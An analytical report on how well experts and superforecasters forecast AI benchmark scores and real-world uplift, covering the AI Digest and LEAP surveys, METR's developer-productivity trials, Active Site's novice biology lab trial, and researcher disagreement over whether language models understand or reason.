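Around the start of 2025, 421 people gave the AI Digest, a publication, their forecasts of AI results for the end of that year. Epoch AI later compared these forecasts with the actual results. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches the level of human experts. Cybench has tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld has simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how many of these ranges contained it.

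| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

These are good forecasts. A forecast of no change from the starting scores would have missed by 26 to 48 points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. The ranges were also about right, with 81% of them containing the result on average. That is much better than usual, since experts' ranges are usually found to be too narrow, but only about a third of participants gave valid ranges.

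Some of the accuracy was luck. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The overall forecast looks almost perfect because these errors partly cancelled out. The starting figure of 24% was OpenAI's own, while the final result came from Epoch AI, whose tests often give lower scores. The OSWorld benchmark changed in July, when its makers revised most of the tasks. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems and leaves out some of the strongest models of the time, so the true best score may have been higher.

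The main forecasting failure was on Cybench, where participants expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, but Epoch AI sees two likely causes in what they wrote. Some relied on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at these tasks might alarm regulators, so they were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what models could do.

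The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about seven points too high. Epoch AI finds this puzzling. It doubts that faulty tasks held the scores down, because it estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty, and models have collectively solved 87% of them. But OpenAI's review found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks, and models may have solved some of those only by remembering details from their training data. Faulty tasks may therefore have held the scores down after all, and the forecasters may have been roughly right about AI's abilities.

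The forecasters were less accurate on questions other than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their ranges included that figure. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many who gave reasons doubted that models could meaningfully help people with little training, much as the biologists had underestimated models on the virology test.

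Most of the participants were not experts in the OECD's sense. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Of the 73% who had some experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of all participants expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their benchmark estimates were about as accurate as those of participants who expected this later, although such views might have led them to overestimate the results.

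### The OECD's projections for 2026

The OECD asked its experts twice how AI would do on the adult literacy and numeracy tests in 2026. In 2016 it asked three of the 11 panel members, Ernest Davis, Kenneth Forbus and Arthur Graesser. By majority vote, they expected AI to answer 91% of the Level 3 literacy questions and 80% of the harder ones. For numeracy the figures were 86% and 40%. In 2021 all 11 members of the second panel answered, and the majority expected AI to solve every question in both tests. The four specialists in mathematical reasoning who joined in 2022 also expected AI to pass the whole numeracy test within five years.

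According to the OECD, the 40% figure is lower than the full panel's estimate of what AI could already do on those questions in 2016. The three experts had been the most sceptical members of the panel about numeracy, so the choice of experts affected the figure more than ten years of expected progress did.

This estimate was almost certainly too low as well. By the end of 2025, the best model solved about 40% of FrontierMath. The mathematics in the hardest questions on the adult test is much simpler, although that test also requires reading charts and pictures.

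The 2021 projection of 100% is harder to assess because the counting rule overstates the experts' confidence. If every expert had been 75% confident that AI would get each question right, they would have expected it to get about three-quarters of them right. The projection would still have been 100%, because the majority rule counts a 75% rating as a Yes. A 2026 system that missed several of the 113 questions would therefore not show that the experts had been too optimistic.

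Both projections were for the same year, and the one made later was much higher. The later panel had a shorter period to predict and had seen the large language models that were the main cause of the progress.

### Forecasts that AI overtook early

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 330 computer scientists, industry specialists, economists and policy experts, as well as 60 superforecasters. In November and December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a recent set of problems, matching the median expert's forecast for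 2030.

The set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment under the article. When the institute asked its question, the best models had each solved one, though not the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than the earlier models combined. Five out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 58%, so the experts' estimate of 14% was probably too low, but by how much is very uncertain.

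In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how long a task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests models on software tasks and measures each task's length by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

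The experts forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months, so they did not expect slow progress. They were probably still too cautious, since AI had made nearly all of that gain with more than seven months to go. But their error is small compared with the effect of testing conditions. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, a larger token limit alone raised the comparable figure from roughly 2 hours to 14.

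The same experts expected progress to slow sharply afterwards. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean one doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months. Medians from separate questions may not be fully consistent, but the experts seem to have extended the trend over the next eight months and not beyond.

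### The Millennium Prize question

The largest surprise appears to be in mathematics, though the question's wording makes it a poor measure of the experts' error. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

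A year later, OpenAI announced a proof for one of the problems. It shows that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow sometimes break down. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof within 88 hours.

Under LEAP's rules, the event to which experts gave only a 10% chance has not happened yet, though it may seem to have. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. If AI only assisted, a panel of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible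 without AI.

The Navier–Stokes proof can't meet these conditions before the autumn of 2028. To count by the end of 2027, a solution had to be published by the end of 2025. The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, and an expert who said 10% will score slightly worse than one who said zero. Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave 2%. For 2030 he gave 40%, about twice the median forecast of either the experts or the superforecasters. The 2030 question is still open because recognition could take longer than two years, and it took seven years for the one problem already solved.

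The experts' written reasons are better evidence of what they thought AI could do than their percentages, which also reflect beliefs about the Clay Institute's procedures. Many who gave low probabilities correctly pointed to the two-year rule. Others thought that the problems needed deep new concepts that AI at the time could not produce, or that AI would need an entirely new architecture. One specialist wrote that the AI of the time seemed unable to do such creative mathematics "at all". That may have been true in September 2025, but anyone who concluded from it that a solution was many years away was wrong.

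Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The Navier–Stokes proof appeared about 20 months later, from a different company. Mayland says Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast more than anything else, and that he had to decide how seriously to take it. Many forecasters did not mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Companies have reasons to exaggerate, but they also know about results outsiders have not seen.

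### When the estimates are good

The most accurate forecasts were for familiar benchmarks, a year or less ahead. A forecaster who knows the last few scores can extend the trend and adjust it modestly, without a theory of intelligence. This worked reasonably well for most of the 2025 benchmarks, and for task length the estimate was at least the right order of magnitude.

Forecasters were wrong more often when they based their estimates on how hard a task seemed. They judged by apparent difficulty with Cybench, and probably with the Olympiad and the virology test too. A task that takes people years of training seems as if it should also be hard for a machine. Mayland mentions the opposite possibility, known as Moravec's paradox, that AI may be good at things people find hard and poor at things they find trivial. The OECD's 2016 panel gave its lowest numeracy rating to a question that people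 find trivial, about counting bottles in a picture.

People who know a test's subject cannot always predict how well AI will do on it. Participants in the biology survey were chosen for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity, which helps in judging how a capability would affect the risk of an epidemic but is less useful for predicting a language model's score. The OECD's first numeracy panel had the reverse problem, since its members knew AI but few had worked on mathematical reasoning. A lack of specialist knowledge cannot explain every error, however, because the experts who underestimated AI's benchmark results in 2022 were forecasting in their own field.

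Superforecasters have not done better than experts on AI. In the 2022 tournament they did worse on all four AI results, and in the biology survey they, like the experts, expected key capabilities to arrive only around 2030. The two groups give similar answers to most LEAP questions, but where they differed in the late 2025 survey, the experts usually expected more progress. Superforecasters earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions, where assuming that little will change is often wise, but that habit may make their AI forecasts less accurate. They seem to be adjusting, as their forecast date for eight-hour tasks is now two years earlier than the experts'.

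When a benchmark has a record of past scores, it seems best to start with the trend and ask experts whether there is a reason to depart from it, such as faulty questions that limit the highest possible score. For a claim about present systems, it is better to run the test. The virology forecasts might have been very different if the participants had first seen how existing models and a few virologists scored.

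### Whether the surprises are a fair sample

These examples may make experts look worse than they are, because people write about surprising errors and rarely about forecasts that were roughly right. People remember the 2022 tournament for four AI results, but 38 of its questions had answers. Forecasters also overestimated some technologies. For 2024, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed 0.01 million. This counts against the idea that experts are always too cautious about technology, though it doesn't make the AI forecasts any better.

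Timing also biases the comparison towards underestimates. If experts say that AI will reach some score in 2030, fast progress can prove them wrong in 2026, but slow progress cannot prove them wrong until 2030. The long-range forecasts already proved wrong are therefore almost all underestimates, even if experts overestimate just as often. The virology test and the 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro both come from this biased sample.

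Questions with a fixed date that has already passed do not have this problem. The AI Digest chose its five benchmarks before anyone knew the results. The forecast was too low on two, too high on one and very close on the other two. This shows a slight tendency to underestimate, much weaker than the headlines about surprises suggest. The three benchmarks in the 2022 tournament are stronger evidence of underestimation, since both groups thought all three results unlikely, but they cover the years when language models improved far more than almost anyone had expected. More questions from that tournament come due in 2030, when researchers can count the forecasts that were too fast along with those that were too slow.

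## Controlled trials of people working with AI

In two 2025 trials, forecasters expected AI to help people at work considerably more than it did, even though experts have underestimated AI's test scores.

The trials measured uplift, the difference in performance between people given an AI system and people without one. Benchmarks can't measure this because they test the system alone, on tasks already written out in full. At work, a person has to decide what to ask, explain the circumstances, check the reply, and then fix or discard it. These steps take time, and the person may do them badly. A panel of experts can take the steps into account but can only guess their combined effect.

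Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is unreliable, since people who choose to use it may be better at their jobs or have easier work. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the AI, or which tasks people may use it for, so other differences tend to even out.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

METR, whose measurements of task length LEAP's experts tried to forecast, ran a trial with 16 software developers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed,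 they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the tasks took two hours on average. Earlier workplace studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work. AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or encouraging people to split their work into smaller pieces. In this trial, the developers defined each task before the coin flip, so neither effect could make them look faster.

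METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate answers. The table shows the predictions and the result as the number of minutes a task would take with AI if it took 100 minutes without it.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
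| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could be quite small, but even a 2% slowdown is far from any of the forecasts. The simple averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this and estimated a 19% slowdown.

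After months of work, the developers still believed that AI had made them faster, although it had saved them no time. They were reasonably good at judging how long tasks would take: the correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6, both with and without AI. Their error was specifically about the effect of AI. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them may therefore be unreliable, even when the respondents have used it for months.

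Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that AI could do little to help. The projects were large and complex, averaging over a million lines of code, and had unwritten conventions that the models did not account for. The models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

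Optimism seems to be an important part of the explanation, since a developer who knew that AI would slow a task down could have done it by hand. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower pace because the work was easier, but the evidence for this is mixed.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero. The first trial found a 19% slowdown, but METR calls the new data only very weak evidence about the size of the change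 since then.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some would not join a study that required them to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

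Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI would halve the time for four of them and not affect the other six. AI would then cut the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, AI cuts the total for the remaining seven from 14 hours to 13, a saving of 7%. The coin flips are still fair, and the estimate is correct for those seven tasks, but it is much too low for the developer's work as a whole.

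A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this explanation. It estimates a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. If the missing tasks were mostly of that kind, the true speed-up was higher than the trial's estimate.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI on them, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent did a task, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

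METR considered several new designs. It could run shorter experiments with better pay, give everyone the same task, or assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last option would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part.

METR has since tried a version of this in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This design measures how much one model improves on another, but not how much either improves on having no AI. The pilot also covered only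 one task, on which progress is unusually easy to measure.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but depend on people's own estimates. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the gain is so large. It distinguishes value from speed because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An employee who produces charts in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but has added little value if nobody needed the charts.

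### Novices in a biology laboratory

The other 2025 trial concerned safety. OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, and policymakers wanted to know whether such models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

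The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The models' safety filters were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus, with no instruction in how to do them. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

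The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to more than doubling them.

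Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect.

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of novices could do a task without AI, the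 central estimate implies that about 43% could do it with AI. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the main result before it was announced. The medians in the table come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

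| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast was about 5 percentage points too high for the internet group and 22 points too high for the AI group. The first error could easily be chance, since five successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. The second error is too large to be chance, because four successes out of 77 imply a true rate of at most about 13%.

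The forecasters overestimated how many additional novices would succeed with AI, but they may have been right about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, or to 2.25 times its level without AI. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from roughly −10 to +7 points, which excludes a 15-point gain. But the interval for the ratio goes up to 2.62, so a ratio of 2.25 is still possible.

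The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the largest errors in predicting success rates, mainly because they overestimated how often novices would succeed, with or without AI. But they came closest to the measured ratio between the two rates. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Both rankings are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists and few successes in the trial.

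Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters saw the result and reconsidered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues had also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a later trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it, and the median answer was 0.7%.

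### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on the written virology test, then overestimated how much the same generation of models would help novices in a laboratory. Some may have overcorrected after hearing about the test. The error may also have little to do with AI, since Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments generally.

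The superforecasters' better performance in the laboratory study fits this. Their habit of expecting little change may have hurt their forecasts of test scores, but it helps when a treatment has little effect.

The forecasters were predicting what the models of 2025 would do for people, and those same models had the high test scores, so the models' age cannot explain the errors. It does limit what the results show about AI today. METR's pilot with Fable 5 suggests that newer models help more, but there is still a gap between test scores and performance on real work. In November 2026, Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

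A small sample partly explains the laboratory result, because that trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It does not explain the developers' slowdown, because even the most favourable end of that trial's confidence interval was a 2% slowdown, compared with forecasts of a speed-up of nearly 40%. Having only 16 developers mainly limits how far the result generalises, since people working on small or unfamiliar projects might have had a very different experience. In an earlier experiment, programmers writing a simple web server from scratch were 56% faster with AI.

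The best-supported explanation is that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work hard. METR had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core code for tasks like those in METR's first trial, but would omit tests or documentation that the projects required. Such code could pass a benchmark that only checks whether it works, but a developer would still have to add what was missing.

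Extra code can also cause delays later. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to study what happened after they adopted AI coding agents. Lines of code rose by 30%, but the number of completed software tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. This was not a randomised trial, so the estimates assume that early adopters would otherwise have developed like later ones.

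In biology, novices working with AI still seem to lack practical skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a separate study in which novices answered biology questions and wrote code on computers. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). So novices can get useful answers from these models when the whole task is done on a computer. In Active Site's laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because a video can show how to handle equipment.

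Poor use of AI may also have contributed. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although pictures might have helped with troubleshooting. Yet participants who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Some failures were due to errors by the models, which on one task often gave wrong technical details that a virologist might have noticed but a novice could not.

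### Cost and delay

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. A member of its team, writing for METR (2026), compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The main obstacles to such trials are therefore time and expertise rather than money. Setting up this one took four people more than a year, and few people have the skills to run one. A benchmark is also much quicker to reuse, since testing a new model takes days, but it stops being informative once every new model beats the experts.

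Developers usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an eight-week trial. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. It ended in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. The METR article proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from any particular release, to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do with AI. If a trial revealed a danger, the company could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. It could not do this for a model that anyone can download, because it cannot take the model back.

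A trial may also underestimate what people will eventually do with a model, since users get better at working with it and other companies build tools around it. Each trial covers only one kind of user, so Active Site's results are little evidence of how much AI would help a team of trained biologists. Trained biologists are harder to recruit, and their success on original research is harder to measure.

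After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. This rise is very gradual, and the forecasters may be underestimating progress, as others did with benchmarks. A repeat of the same size would probably not settle this, because 7% and 11% of 77 people differ by only about three people.

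## Where computer scientists disagree about present AI

Computer scientists still disagree about whether language models understand language, whether they reason, and how far current methods can go. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people interpreting the questions differently. Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer.

### A survey from before ChatGPT

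Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two articles at the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement, with no neutral option, and then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

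Respondents split almost evenly on understanding, with 51% agreeing that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense" if it had enough data and computing power. On average, they guessed that 49% would agree, so they knew the question was controversial. The statement was about what some model could do, so a respondent could agree with it while believing that no model in 2022 understood anything. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some respondents evidently believed that a model could understand language even if no such test could show it.

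The guesses were much worse on scaling, which means making existing kinds of systems larger and giving them more data and computing power. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree that scaling up established techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP this century, but only 17% did. Respondents who were "completely confident" in their guesses made slightly larger errors than those who were only slightly confident.

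The even split on understanding also depends on who answered. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. If Americans had made up 35% of the respondents and each group had answered as it did, overall agreement would have been about 46%. This correction is rough, because the association's members and its recent authors are not the same people, but it is about as large as the survey's sampling error.

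### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

For its report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, convened 24 experienced researchers and invited its whole community to answer a survey. It received 475 responses, about two-thirds from academics. *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* (zohaibahd) reports that 76% thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people at most mental work.

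Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, which makes such percentages hard to interpret. For example, 79% of those who answered disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. But only 36% of the 475 respondents answered this part, so the 79% amounts to about 28% of everyone who took the survey. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, warns about this self-selection. It concludes that most of those who answered think AI is overhyped, which is probably right, although the statement did not specify whose perception was wrong or in which direction. The 76% may also leave out many of the 475.

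The most detailed list of present weaknesses comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked the panel's members to name the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025, and sorted the replies into seven groups. In the next survey, 277 experts forecast what percentage of the panel would agree, at the end of 2030, that each limitation was still serious, meaning that it continued to constrain the economic value or real-world impact of the best systems. The table gives LEAP's published median forecast for each limitation and the range containing the middle half of the experts' forecasts.

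| Limitation named in 2025 | Median forecast for 2030 | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot reliably notice and correct its own errors, or keep learning after training | 55% | 30–70% |
| Performs badly in the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
| Performs badly on tasks unlike its training | 50% | 25–60% |
| Gives plausible but false information | 35% | 20–60% |
| Reasons shallowly outside mathematics and coding | 30% | 20–57% |
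| Cannot coordinate well with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Cannot remember things across sessions | 20% | 10–40% |

These figures are forecasts of what the panel will say five years later, not opinions about present AI. The 30% for shallow reasoning is the median expert's guess, not the share of experts who thought that AI reasoned shallowly in 2025. The 2022 survey showed that researchers could badly misjudge their colleagues' opinions even at the time, so there is reason to be cautious about these forecasts. The list of limitations is better evidence about 2025, but it is unranked, so it does not show how many experts had each complaint.

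LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 was also mostly about the future. Among experts who had answered the same question in 2025, the share who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely be comparable to electricity's rose from 38% to 53%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The rise is fairly small for a year of fast progress, and it does not show what the experts thought AI could already do.

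### Words with several meanings

Researchers who say that language models "reason" often mean something different by the word than researchers who deny it. AAAI asked its respondents which properties a process must have to count as reasoning. Of those who answered this part, 77.5% chose the ability to incorporate knowledge, 72.5% the ability to provide explanations, and 56.9% the use of several steps. Only 37.4% required a guarantee that the results are correct.

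Under the more popular criteria, a chatbot is reasoning when it works through the turbine question in steps and explains its answer. The strictest criterion requires a guarantee that the reasoning is sound, so the chatbot wouldn't qualify even if it got the question right every time. Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, who chaired the chapter on reasoning, explain that formal reasoning guarantees true conclusions from true premises. Engineers use software that reasons this way to verify computer hardware and to check that communications protocols are safe. Language models produce plausible reasoning, which may be right but carries no such guarantee. The chairs think this difference is especially important when a system acts on its own and a mistake could hurt someone. They also acknowledge that people find reasoning with guarantees difficult, so the strictest criterion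 would rule out much human reasoning too.

Researchers also disagree about what "understanding" means. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside language. Others judge understanding only by what a system can do. Michael and colleagues left the word undefined because any definition would have offended someone, and asked respondents to use it as they thought the field should. Many respondents said they would have preferred a definition, but no more than 5% called any of the questions ill-posed.

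Broader terms such as "intelligence" and "AGI" are also hard to define. In *Research Community Perspectives*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in language technology, neuroscience and other fields about what "intelligence" means. Respondents agreed most on generalization, adaptability and reasoning as criteria, though reasoning is itself in dispute. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls AGI a contested term and provides a table of other people's definitions instead of its own.

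LEAP's 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. Someone with a looser definition could say that AGI already exists and still agree with that expert about every test result.

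The remedy is to agree on a definition of the word, or to drop it and describe the behaviour. Bender and an engineer impressed by chatbots might agree about which questions a model can answer, which would leave only a philosophical disagreement.

### One task or a general ability

The OECD's numeracy panel split over whether to rate narrow systems or a general one, and the same confusion affects public debate. *AI Perception vs. Reality* uses a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If people had only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, rockets and container ships, almost anything they said about vehicles would be true of some and false of others. Someone who hears that "AI" has won a mathematics medal may wrongly conclude that the software in their phone is good at arithmetic.

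Even when two people mean the same system, they can disagree about how far its successes extend. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* states that AI already performs at the level of human experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, which gives optimists a strong starting point. It also explains why this may not carry over to other work. When a computer can check an answer, developers can train a model further by rewarding correct answers. This is harder to do for a business strategy, whose results may take years to appear and may have many causes.

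Experiments outside structured tests partly support the sceptics. AISI describes one in which Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a vending machine business, which did not make a profit. But the experiment used an earlier model and covered only one kind of work.

A shared test could settle much of this disagreement. Both sides would choose a set of unfamiliar tasks in advance, including some that a computer cannot mark, and agree on what score would change their minds. AISI suggests watching for wins in competitions with human judges, such as essay prizes. Tests with human judges cost more than automatic ones, and the judges may disagree, but a sceptic who helped choose the tasks could not easily dismiss the result.

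### Standards of reliability

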